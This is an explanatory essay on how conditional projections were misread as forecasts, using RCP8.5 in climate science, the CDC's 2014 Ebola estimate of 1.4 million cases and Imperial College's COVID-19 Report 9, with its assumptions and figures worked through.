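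Official assessments helped spread the "business as usual" label. The US Fourth National Climate Assessment, published in 2017 and 2018, prominently claimed that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC, saying it ignored its own guidance and labelled RCP8.5 as the only business-as-usual scenario of the four. Hausfather puts more weight on poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate modellers who used them. These explanations are compatible. When an assessment includes only one no-policy pathway, readers can easily take it as the default, whatever its authors intend.

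Newspapers and websites then repeated this framing from the research. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say* describes how climate studies often presented RCP8.5 as the outcome to expect if current conditions continued. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* repeated the error even while covering the correction, stating that RCP8.5 "was meant to give policy makers a glimpse of a 'business as usual' world".

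Some senior scientists still defended the label. Chris Field, who had co-chaired part of the IPCC's fifth assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, replied to Pielke and Ritchie that RCP8.5 had long been described as "a 'business-as-usual' pathway" with no climate policies in place. Heins quotes them in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science* as calling this description "100% accurate". It is accurate in the energy modellers' sense, with "a" rather than "the" before "business-as-usual". But their reply doesn't answer the complaint that other people had read the phrase in the second sense and planned accordingly.

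Pielke and Ritchie call RCP8.5 the most commonly used of the four pathways. Hausfather writes that "hundreds" of papers called it business as usual in the years after the IPCC's fifth assessment, though he doesn't explain how he got that number. A count of all papers that mention RCP8.5 would be larger, but it would be weaker evidence of how the scenario was used, because it would include work by ice-sheet researchers who needed a high case and made no claim about its likelihood. Schmidt calls it "dumb and lazy" to treat the number of mentions as evidence of misconduct. A useful count would have to record how each paper used the scenario, and whether "business as usual" meant "no new policy" or "the most likely future".

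### Ritchie and Dowlatabadi on coal

In 2017 Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 was a poor scenario even as a worst case, because it required more coal than people could plausibly mine. In the title of one paper, they asked why climate scenarios "return to coal" (reading list on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, 2018). According to McSweeney and colleagues, the pair called the necessary fivefold increase "exceptionally unlikely".

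Published figures for the projected increase in coal use vary, partly because they start from different years. Riahi's team projected that coal use in 2100 would be almost ten times its 2000 level. World coal use grew by nearly half in about a decade after 2000, so the same projected amount is between six and seven times the later level. Hausfather gives a figure of 6.5 times, using a slightly later starting point.

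The energy model behind RCP8.5 calculates the cheapest way to meet demand, so its fuel mix depends on the future costs that the modellers assume. According to the 2017 critique, as Pielke summarises it in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, the modellers extended the rapid growth of Chinese coal use in the 2000s and assumed that coal supply could meet any level of demand in the model. They also assumed that coal would replace conventional oil as a source of liquid fuel as oil became scarce. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi wrote that coal investment costs kept falling in the scenario while the learning curves for solar, wind and nuclear power "remain static".

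Riahi and colleagues describe the last assumption a little differently. They gave renewable energy a learning rate below 10 percent, meaning that costs fall by less than a tenth each time the world's installed capacity doubles. After ten doublings, a solar panel costs 35 percent of its original price at a 10 percent learning rate and 11 percent at a 20 percent rate. The lower rate therefore makes solar power about three times as expensive, and a model that selects the cheapest fuel will then project more coal use. Pielke points out that the price of solar panels had already been falling for decades, faster than the pathways assumed.

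The argument about reserves is harder to judge. Pielke considers it decisive that RCP8.5 would need five times the world's proven coal reserves. But proven reserves can grow, as oil reserves did after 1972. Coal may be different. The same reading list on Curry's blog includes two 2007 reports, by the Energy Watch Group and the US National Academies, as evidence that official coal reserve figures were too high. Both came out before RCP8.5, so they could have been used in developing it.

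Coal use had recently been growing fast, which supported the scenario's assumption that it would keep doing so. Global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent in the decade before 2011, and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. The coal assumption looks weakest for the late twenty-first century, because by then the scenario has extended a decade of unusual Chinese growth to ninety years of growth everywhere. When climate researchers retired the scenario in 2026, the main dispute became whether it had ever been plausible.

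When energy modellers tried to reach 8.5 watts again for the 2017 Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, they succeeded with only one of the five stories about society, the one that combined very fast economic growth with heavy use of fossil fuels. A story with middling assumptions led to about 6.5 watts. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that reaching 8.5 takes several high assumptions at once, whereas many combinations lead to 6 or 7 because a high value for one factor can offset a low value for another.

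### The comment in Nature and the replies

The criticism reached a much wider audience in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, told readers of Nature to stop using the worst case "as the most likely outcome". They wrote that the world described by RCP8.5 was becoming "increasingly implausible with every passing year". According to E&E News, they were also concerned that an exaggerated starting point makes climate targets look harder to reach than they are.

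Shortly before, Hausfather and Ritchie had estimated that business as usual would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, rather than 4 or 5°C. They used the term to mean the most likely future given the policies and cheaper technology that already existed. Their figure and the 4.3°C for RCP8.5 were therefore for different futures, even though people called both business as usual. The difference doesn't show that climate scientists had revised their estimates of how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases.

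On the day the comment appeared, Michael Mann, a climate scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, objected to it in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He complained that a Wall Street Journal article had already used the earlier 3°C estimate to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. His worry about how people would use the estimate was reasonable, but it does not affect whether the estimate was right. Hausfather and Peters had anticipated this objection, writing that their admission "does not make climate action less urgent".

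In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate that if the upshot was that people stopped saying "business as usual", "that is fine with me, but just not very substantive". This is a fair response for a climate modeller, because the label doesn't change the physics. It is less satisfactory for a city engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who might spend the money differently if RCP8.5 is a remote possibility. Schmidt later wrote that consultants and banks had used climate projections "as if they were real predictions".

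### Did emissions track RCP8.5?

The best-known defence of the scenario came in August 2020 from Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy of the Woods Hole Research Center. They calculated that global cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5, as ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* reports. They concluded that RCP8.5 was the best pathway for studying the effects of climate change up to 2050, according to the press release *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts to 2050* (2020).

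Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the total largely determines the warming. But a change in the trend of annual emissions shows up only slowly in the total. Suppose emissions in a scenario grow by 2 percent a year from 2005, while actual emissions grow at that rate until 2012 and then stay flat. By 2020, annual emissions are 15 percent below the scenario, but the total since 2005 is less than 5 percent below it. McSweeney and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

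A year before the defence appeared, Peters had given Hausfather another reason for caution: all the pathways start from the same emissions in the same year, so in the early years the world will seem to be on track for every one of them. A match over fifteen years therefore doesn't show which pathway the world will follow for the next eighty. In 2021, Pielke, Ritchie and two colleagues made a more demanding comparison, using observed emissions combined with energy agencies' projections up to 2045. They found that RCP8.5 already differed substantially from this combined record.

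Under current and stated policies, Schwalm and his colleagues also expected emissions between 2030 and 2050 to fall between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. They argued that feedbacks missing from the scenarios, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost, would make up some of the shortfall from RCP8.5. When researchers ran climate models with RCP8.5's emissions and used them to calculate the concentrations, forcing in 2100 averaged 8.75 watts per square metre, 0.25 watts more than in the standard version. Forcing in a mid-range no-policy future is about 2 watts below 8.5, so a feedback of that size would close only about an eighth of the gap. However, the models left out some feedbacks, including permafrost.

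The case for using RCP8.5 is stronger up to 2050 than up to 2100, because the pathways have had less time to separate. But even a perfect match with past emissions would not have shown that the scenario was accurate. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and governments adopted some climate policies between 2005 and 2020. If emissions matched RCP8.5 despite those policies, emissions would have been higher without them, and the scenario would have been too low for those years.

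### Scoring a forecast the modellers did not make

Some scientists and journalists mistakenly presented RCP8.5 as a forecast. Critics then took it as one, compared it with actual emissions, and wrongly declared that the modellers had failed. In 2015, Fabius Maximus wrote of "hundreds of predictions about our certain doom". When researchers retired the scenario in 2026, politicians treated the decision as an admission of failure.

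The critics had a point about anyone who told the public, or a client, that the world was heading for RCP8.5. That was a prediction, and by 2020 it looked like a poor one. The forecasters can't excuse it by pointing out that the scenario was conditional, because they had removed the condition. But the criticism doesn't extend to Riahi's team, who had labelled the scenario as high compared with others and attached no probability to it. The fair complaint against the team is the one Ritchie and Dowlatabadi made about coal and solar costs, which they could have made in 2011 without waiting to see how emissions changed.

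Emissions lower than those in RCP8.5 are not evidence against the climate models, because the models projected 4.3°C of warming for a world that does reach a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre.

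## 2014 to 2016: the estimate of 1.4 million Ebola cases

Researchers can check an epidemic projection within months, whereas RCP8.5 runs to 2100. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if the response did not improve and people did not change their behaviour. By that date, the two countries had reported fewer than 19,000 cases.

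### From reported cases to 1.4 million

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it, so the number of new infections depends on how people care for patients and bury the dead. The model divides patients into three groups with different daily risks of infecting others. In the model, patients are infectious for six days, including any time before a traditional burial.

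| Where patients are | People infected per day | People infected in six days |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital or an Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| At home or in the community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| At home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The team adjusted these risks, the share of patients in each group and the number of infected arrivals until the model matched the cases reported by 28 August. The model then estimated 1,552 cases for Liberia, which had reported 1,550, but this match proves little because the team had fitted the model to those reports. Reports from the next two weeks were a better check, and compared with them, the model's estimates were about 9 percent too high for Liberia and 7 percent too low for Sierra Leone.

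The team's scenarios start with 10 percent of patients in treatment units and 8 percent isolated elsewhere. The average patient then infects 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5 other people, so the epidemic grows exponentially. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The model projected about 8,000 cases in the two countries by 30 September. Six doublings in the 16 weeks to 20 January would give 512,000, close to the 550,000 that the CDC published.

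The team estimated how many cases had gone unreported by comparing the model's figure for hospital beds in use with an estimate from experts. For Liberia on 28 August, the model gave 143 beds and the experts gave 320. The team concluded that there were about 2.5 times as many cases as the official count, and applied the same factor to Sierra Leone. However, 320 divided by 143 is 2.2. Full treatment units may have turned patients away, which could justify a higher factor, but the team did not give this as the reason. Multiplying 550,000 by 2.5 gives about 1.4 million. Nearly all of these cases would have been in Liberia, a country of 4.3 million people.

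The team presented the difference between the two totals as the range of uncertainty about the number of cases. That range leaves out uncertainty about growth, which was at least as large. If the 6,000 cases projected for Liberia on 30 September had doubled every 20 days, they would have reached about 290,000 by 20 January. If they had doubled every 15 days, they would have reached about a million, before any correction for unreported cases.

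### The condition and the scenarios with more isolation

The projection was for an epidemic without "additional interventions or changes in community behavior", such as fewer unsafe burials. This condition excluded spontaneous behaviour change as well as new action by governments, but not the response already under way, since the model included some patients in treatment units. The CDC repeated the condition for the public in *Questions and Answers* (2014).

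Meltzer's team also modelled a better response. In one scenario, the share of patients in treatment units or isolated elsewhere rises from 18 percent in late August to 70 percent by 22 December, and the epidemic is almost over by 20 January. At 70 percent, the average patient infects about 0.65 other people, so cases fall about as fast as they had risen. By the same calculation, growth stops when about half of patients are isolated.

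A second scenario was meant to show the effect of delay. If treatment units start to expand on 23 September and hold 70 percent of patients three months later, new cases peak at 1,335 a day. If the expansion starts a month later, the peak is 4,178 a day. If it starts two months later, there are 10,184 new cases a day on 20 January and the number is still rising.

The United States and international organisations had recently promised to pay for more treatment and isolation. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as these measures took effect, so they did not expect 1.4 million cases.

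### Matching the countries and dates

Journalists often compared the 1.4 million with the wrong count. In January 2015, Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted* asked what happened to the infections the CDC "forecasted" and gave the actual total as 21,200. That total included Guinea, which the CDC had left out of its projection, and covered only reported cases. The final count of 28,616, given in *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*, also includes Guinea and runs to the end of the epidemic in June 2016.

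The table compares reported cases with projections not corrected for under-reporting. The December figures come from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), and the January count comes from a US government fact sheet, *West Africa* (2015).

| | Projected | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |
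| Both countries, 20 January (reported: 21 January) | 550,000 | 18,818 | 29 |

The projection of 1.4 million cases includes a correction for underreporting, so the reported cases need one too before the two are compared. By January 2015 the CDC was multiplying reported cases by 1.5 for Liberia and by 2 for Sierra Leone. These factors give about 33,000 cases for the two countries combined, so the projection was about 42 times the corrected total.

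In Sierra Leone, the epidemic exceeded the CDC's projected total of 7,600 even though the response had improved, so the model must have underestimated how fast Ebola would spread there. The error was small compared with the one for Liberia, but it shows why it was misleading for Sheridan (2014) and many other news reports to call the projection a "worst-case scenario". The CDC had assumed that conditions would stay the same, but they could have become worse.

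Some reports included the no-intervention condition in one place and omitted it in another. A subheading in the Maclean's article *Ebola* said that cases "were supposed to" reach 1.4 million, though the text included the words "if left unchecked". The CDC was also careless when it called the figure of 226,000 cases for Liberia a "previous forecast" in its January update.

### The exchange in Nature

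On 4 November 2014 Declan Butler, a reporter for Nature, wrote that in this epidemic "on-the-ground data contradict the projections of published models". He listed several forecasts that had missed, according to Medical Xpress' *Outbreak forecasts sometimes wrong because they work* (2014). A low case count contradicts a projection like the CDC's only if the response and people's behaviour stayed the same.

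Caitlin Rivers (2014), in *Ebola*, replied three weeks later on behalf of a large group of researchers. She argued that Butler had misrepresented the models' purpose. She said that the models had helped to inspire the international response, and that researchers had used later ones to compare possible interventions. She also wrote that reported cases falling below the modelled baseline were an early sign that the response was working.

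Rivers was right that a model can be useful without predicting the outcome. Her claim about the baseline is weaker, because the baseline could also have been too high. Only re-running the model with the actual isolation and burial practices could show whether it was.

Modellers had also encouraged people to read their work as forecasts. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, by Rivers's own team, included "model forecasts" to the end of December in which the epidemic showed no sign of peaking. The team also found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop it. Reported cases peaked in Liberia in September and in Sierra Leone in November. The actual response included more than those two measures, so the peaks don't refute the finding about them, but Butler could reasonably count the forecast as a miss.

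### Liberia's early peak

The critics' best evidence is the timing in Liberia. Weekly cases there peaked at about 600 in mid-September, according to the CDC's later figures. The CDC published its projection on 26 September, soon after the new international commitments. Most of the promised treatment units were presumably not yet open, so they can't have caused cases to peak, although they may well have sped up the later decline. WFSU's *Could Ebola Be Slowing Down in Liberia* (2014) reported that the decline was visible in the World Health Organization's charts by 9 October.

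People in Liberia may have started to avoid contact with the sick and to bury the dead more safely before the new units opened. If so, the projection's condition no longer held, and the early peak doesn't count against the model. But the model may also have been wrong about how Ebola spreads. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity to the cessation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* examined whether some people were much more exposed than others. An outbreak can then slow once the most exposed people have been infected, while most of the population is still susceptible. The case counts alone can't show how much each explanation contributed. Epidemiologists later faced the same question about voluntary precautions against COVID-19.

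The CDC extended the early growth too far. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, but theirs ran for nearly five. Stopping after three months, at the same rate of growth, would have given roughly 75,000 reported cases instead of 550,000. They could also have let conditions change during the projection. Another model from that autumn, described in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, allowed rates of hospitalisation and safe burial to vary over time.

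*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and found 22 models that projected cases without any additional response. Eighteen of them projected too many cases. The average percentage error grew by 29 percent for each extra week ahead, and was 90 percent lower in models that used some method to slow the growth over time. These comparisons don't separate model error from the effect of a better response, but they show that a planner who needed a forecast would have done better with a model in which growth slows.

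The University of Michigan's *Faulty modeling studies led to overstated predictions of Ebola outbreak* (2015) reports that Aaron King, an ecologist there, thought the early modellers had "quite rightly" alerted the world, but that most of their predictions "turned out to be overstated". Chretien and colleagues identified one way modellers had become overconfident. When modellers used running totals of cases instead of weekly counts, their estimates of how many people each patient infects had much narrower margins of error. Each running total includes all the earlier ones, so the data look smoother and more informative than they are.

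A forecast could also be too low. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted levelling-off curves to Liberia's case counts up to 23 October and correctly concluded that exponential growth was over. It forecast that Ebola would infect 0.1 to 0.12 percent of the population in total, or about 4,300 to 5,200 people. Liberia had reported 8,478 cases by 21 January.

The CDC did much better when it used EbolaResponse again in January 2015. Assuming no further changes in the response or behaviour, it projected about 29,600 reported cases in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea by 20 March. The World Health Organization reported 24,842 in its update of 23 March, so the projection was about 19 percent too high after twelve weeks. Growth had already slowed by January, which made cases easier to project than in September.

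### The CDC's review of its own modelling

In 2016 CDC staff, including the modellers, assessed eight of the agency's projects from the epidemic. Their paper, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues), concluded that the models had helped officials make key decisions and had shown that existing tools could stop the epidemic. It called the initial estimates a "worst-case scenario" that the international community had responded to prevent. By March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid. The projection probably helped raise some of this money, though governments had promised part of it before the CDC published.

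As evidence that the model was accurate, the review quotes *Ebola in West Africa* (2015), by Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, and Inger Damon, a co-author of the 2014 projection. They compared Liberia's cases with the scenario in which isolation improves, which is a better test than comparing them with the 1.4 million. That scenario gave 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January, and they wrote that 8,500 to 24,000 had occurred. The lower figure matches the reported cases. They don't explain the upper figure, which is 2.8 times the lower one, although the CDC's own correction factor for Liberia was by then only 1.5.

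The match also depends on their choice of scenario. They used the one that starts on 24 August in the 2014 paper, though they give the date as 24 September. In that scenario, more than half of patients are isolated by late September, close to when Liberia's epidemic began to decline. In the scenario showing the effect of delay, the isolated share stays just below half until 22 December, and cases peak at 1,335 a day, more than fifteen times Liberia's actual peak.

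Frieden and Damon inferred from the similar shape of the curves that isolation had improved about as fast as the model assumed, so using that inference to test the model would be circular. The 2016 review does cite an estimate that in Liberia, between 23 September and 31 October, about 20 percent of patients were in treatment units and 35 percent were in community care or similar settings. The total of about 55 percent is enough for cases to fall in the model. But the review doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at these figures, so the percentages aren't enough to establish whether the model was right.

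The review is more critical of how the CDC communicated its results. The modellers usually had a week or less to answer a question, and people unfamiliar with modelling struggled to interpret the estimates and their assumptions. Meltzer and colleagues concluded that publishing in journals was not enough, and recommended regular discussion with the people who use the results. The assumptions could easily change in public explanations. In January 2015, the CDC's *Questions and Answers* described the September figures as what could happen "if nothing were done", although the model had included the treatment units already open in August.

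## March 2020: what Imperial College's Report 9 projected

By mid-March 2020, COVID-19 had reached 146 countries and no vaccine was available. On 16 March, Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the epidemic. It also projected deaths under dozens of possible responses, with the lowest projection being 5,600 deaths in Great Britain.

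### R0 and the infection fatality ratio

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If R0 is above 1, the epidemic grows. The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. It is lower than the share of confirmed cases who die, because many people with mild infections never take a test.

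Epidemiologists can't observe R0 directly, so they infer it from how fast cases grow and how long it takes one person to infect the next. Ferguson and colleagues chose an R0 of 2.4, based on the early epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, which meant cases would double about every five days. The virus turned out to be spreading faster in Europe. Sullum (2020) reported in *No, British Epidemiologist Neil Ferguson Has Not 'Drastically Downgraded' His Worst-Case Projection* that by 25 March Ferguson was raising his estimate of R0 to about 3.

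The fatality ratio also came from Chinese data. The original estimate for China was 0.66 percent, according to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality*. Ferguson's team adjusted it because some age groups catch the virus more often than others, then applied the result to the population of Great Britain. This gave 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.4 to 1.4 percent. The ratio ranged from 0.002 percent for children under ten to 9.3 percent for people aged 80 or over.

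### How the virus spreads in the model

Many epidemic models track only how many people are susceptible, infected or immune. The Imperial model, which the team had developed years earlier to plan for pandemic influenza, is individual-based, meaning it simulates each person separately. The team used census and population data to place these simulated people in households across the country, then assigned them to schools and workplaces within realistic commuting distances.

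An infected person in the model can pass the virus on at home, at school, at work or through random encounters in the community, which are less likely between people who live far apart. About a third of infections happen in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. People develop symptoms 5.1 days after infection on average and become infectious 12 hours before that. Those with symptoms are 50 percent more infectious than those without. Everyone who recovers is immune, at least in the short term. The team introduced infections from early January and adjusted their number until the model matched the deaths each country had reported by 14 March.

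Modelling individuals allowed the team to represent particular measures and their side effects. When schools close in the model, for example, students' families have 50 percent more contact at home and 25 percent more in the community. When a household goes into quarantine, its members cut their community contacts by 75 percent but double their contacts at home. The team assumed that only half of households would comply.

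Some of the assumptions came from influenza. The team assumed that people had twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere, because this reproduced children's infection rates in past influenza pandemics. They also assumed that children spread COVID-19 as easily as adults, though one scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre pointed out that there was little data on this. This assumption probably matters more for the projected effect of closing schools than for the projected number of deaths without measures, since the team set R0 for the whole population separately.

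### From 81 percent infected to 510,000 deaths

With an R0 of 2.4 and no response, 81 percent of people in the model catch the virus. Great Britain had about 65 million inhabitants, so a rough calculation of the deaths is:

65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

The simulation gave 510,000, about 8 percent more. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since a fatality ratio of 0.95 percent would give 500,000. The rest presumably comes from the ages of the people the model infects. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million deaths, while the simulation gave 2.2 million. Americans are younger on average than the British, so a smaller share of those infected would die.

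The fatality ratio was the largest source of uncertainty. Its credible interval alone gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths in Great Britain. Ferguson and colleagues reported how the total changes with R0, from 410,000 deaths at 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6, but they did not give a range for the fatality ratio beside the 510,000, so a reader could easily have thought that figure more precise than it was.

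The World Economic Forum (2020), like many others, described the projection as a "worst-case scenario". It assumed the worst case for the response, which was no intervention, but the team used only middle values for R0 and the fatality ratio. The death total was also optimistic because it excluded any extra deaths from hospitals running out of room, although the model projected that peak demand for critical care would be more than 30 times the supply.

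The team's figures show roughly how much this omission could matter. They assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people need hospital treatment, that 30 percent of those need critical care, and that half of the patients in critical care survive. In an epidemic with 53 million infections, about 350,000 people would survive because of critical care. Peak demand was 180,000 beds and Great Britain could provide about 5,000, so many of those 350,000 would have died too. With no response, deaths could therefore have been well above 510,000, even if the team was right about R0 and the fatality ratio.

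### Why the model infects 81 percent and not 88 percent

A simple equation from the 1920s also links R0 to the share of people who eventually catch a virus. Call that share z. If people mix completely at random, each infected person exposes R0 others on average, so everyone in the population is exposed R0 × z times on average over the whole epidemic. The chance of never being exposed is then e^(−R0 z). The people who are never exposed are also the people who escape infection, so:

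1 − z = e^(−R0 z)

For an R0 of 2.4, the solution is about 0.88, because e^(−2.4 × 0.88) is 0.12. Under the simple equation, 88 percent of people would therefore catch the virus, compared with 81 percent in the Imperial model.

The gap probably arises mainly because people in the model do not mix at random. They meet the same relatives and colleagues repeatedly. If a girl brings the virus home and infects her brother and both her parents, her father has nobody left to infect at home, however infectious he is. People also differ in how many contacts they have. Those with the most contacts tend to catch the virus early, so those still susceptible later have fewer contacts than average, and the epidemic ends sooner. The model also makes some people far more infectious than others, but in a large epidemic this would not by itself change the final share of people infected.

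*Beyond R0* (2020) warns that the assumptions behind the simple equation rarely hold in practice. In *Final attack ratio in SIR epidemic models for multigroup populations*, Lunelli and Pugliese modelled people who mix both within groups and with the whole population. They proved that fewer people catch the virus than under random mixing if transmission within the groups is strong enough and differs from group to group, but they also found cases in which more people catch it. Ferguson's team did not break down the reasons for their result.

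If 88 percent of people had caught the virus, projected deaths would have been proportionally higher, at about 550,000. The more realistic mixing therefore lowered the projection by about 40,000 deaths, far less than the uncertainty in the fatality ratio could change it.

### The condition, and the words "we would predict"

Ferguson and colleagues state at the start of their results that the projection assumes the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Like the CDC's condition for Ebola, this excludes spontaneous behaviour change as well as government action. The team did not expect the condition to hold, and in their introduction they call it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour significantly even if governments ordered nothing.

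The choice of verb in Report 9 was less careful. Report 9 states that "in an unmitigated epidemic, we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths in GB". The word "would" makes this a projection, but the same paragraph uses "we predict" for the 81 percent, and the paper uses "predicted" throughout for the results of every scenario. A journalist who wrote that Imperial had predicted half a million deaths was using the team's own verb but leaving out the condition.

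The number does not appear in the summary or the closing discussion, which both focus on the deaths that would happen even with moderate measures. But the team did not say beside it that it was not a forecast. Imperial College London's *Timing and Triggering of NPIs* (2020), which the same group wrote for government advisers on 5 March, has a note, added when it was published, telling readers not to interpret the results "as a forecast of what is most likely to happen".

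In evidence to the UK Parliament, Professor Woolhouse recommended that modellers give a range of outcomes under carefully explained scenarios, because he did not think a single prediction was helpful. Report 9 contains such a range, but most people heard only the highest figure.

### Mitigation and suppression

Most of the paper is about what different responses would achieve. The team divided them into two strategies by their effect on R, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1, so immunity builds up while hospitals face a lower peak. Suppression brings R below 1, so cases fall, but they rise again if the measures end before there is a vaccine.

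The table shows the projected deaths in Great Britain. The suppression results cover two years.

| Response | Deaths if R0 is 2.4 | Deaths for all values of R0 tested |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 410,000–550,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing of over-70s | 257,000–259,000 | 234,000–259,000 |
| Mitigation: all combinations | 257,000–501,000 | 234,000–501,000 |
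| Suppression: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing of everyone and school closures | 8,700–51,000 | 5,600–51,000 |
| Suppression: all combinations | 8,700–100,000 | 5,600–120,000 |

For mitigation, the team assumed that the government would act once 100 to 3,000 cases had been in critical care, and would lift the measures after three months, or four for the over-70s. The best combination of measures halved projected deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds. That still left at least eight times as many patients as critical care beds at the peak, and 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths in the United States.

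Adding school closures to the best combination of measures raised projected deaths from 258,000 to as many as 363,000. Closing schools slows the epidemic, so fewer people are immune when the three months are over, and a second wave follows. Much of that wave probably comes after the over-70s have stopped keeping their distance. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the government would lift the measures on schedule, even while cases were rising.

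For suppression, the government switches on distancing and school closures when new cases in critical care exceed a threshold of between 60 and 400 a week, and switches them off when the number falls to between a quarter and three quarters of that threshold. With all four measures in use, an R0 of 2.4, and measures lifted at a quarter of the threshold, Report 9 projects 8,700 deaths if the government acts at 60 cases a week and 39,000 if it waits for 400. In both cases, distancing is in force for more than 70 percent of the two years.

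The suppression figures also assume that people cut their community contacts by 75 percent whenever the government asks them to. The paper's highest projection for Great Britain is about 100 times its lowest. The team did not estimate how likely each response was, but it did call the one behind the 510,000 figure unlikely. Anyone who read that figure as a forecast was assuming that response.

Other researchers can check the tables by reproducing them from the files that Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released in *CovidSim Report 9*. This check is not a substitute for re-running the model with the measures that governments took.

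### Report 12 and 40 million deaths

Ten days later the Imperial team published Report 12, a similar projection for 202 countries. Walker, Whittaker and colleagues (2020) estimated that without any interventions COVID-19 "would have resulted in" 7.0 billion infections (about 90 percent of the world's population) and 40 million deaths during 2020. The implied fatality ratio is just under 0.6 percent, lower than in Great Britain because most countries have younger populations. Walker and colleagues cautioned that their data came from China and high-income countries, and that deaths in poorer countries could be substantially higher.

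The wording "would have" is better than "we would predict" because it shows that the condition no longer held. By 26 March many governments were imposing strict measures. But the summary still drops part of the condition. It starts by describing a world without interventions "or spontaneous social distancing", then mentions only interventions when it gives the figure of 40 million a paragraph later.

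Walker and colleagues also estimated that mitigation would save 20 million lives. Suppression would save 38.7 million, leaving 1.3 million deaths, if every country started when weekly deaths reached 0.2 per 100,000 people. If countries waited until 1.6 per 100,000, it would save 30.7 million, leaving 9.3 million deaths.

### What Report 9 changed

On the day Report 9 came out, Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel. A national lockdown followed on 23 March. According to The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020), many people cited the report as the reason for the stricter measures. *The coronavirus response*, which criticises the modelling, also concludes that Imperial's models informed much of British policy.

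It is less clear how much the published report itself mattered, because advisers had seen similar work for weeks. New Statesman (2020) dates the team's first warnings to mid-January. On 2 March the group produced *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (Imperial College London, 2020), a table comparing the effects of different measures. Ministers also had other modellers to rely on. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used a separate model, built at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, to project an epidemic with and without measures. Thompson (2020) explains in *Epidemiological models are important tools for guiding COVID-19 interventions* that these findings went to a modelling committee that reported to SAGE, the government's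 scientific advisory group for emergencies.

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that, in the days before publication, they had doubled the estimate of critical care demand used in earlier plans, based on cases in Italy and the UK. The National Health Service had also become more certain about how many beds it could add. On this account, the decisive finding was that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals, and news from Italy might have led the government to the same conclusion without Report 9.

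People also disagree about which number persuaded the government. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the figure of more than 500,000 had been used to justify strict measures, some of which critics considered too severe. By then, some of those critics were also claiming that Ferguson had retracted the figure. Pavilion Health Today linked the British decision to the warning that a quarter of a million people could die, which is the projection for mitigation. That account fits the report better, because the government was choosing between mitigation and suppression, and the projection of 510,000 deaths with no response did not help it choose between them.

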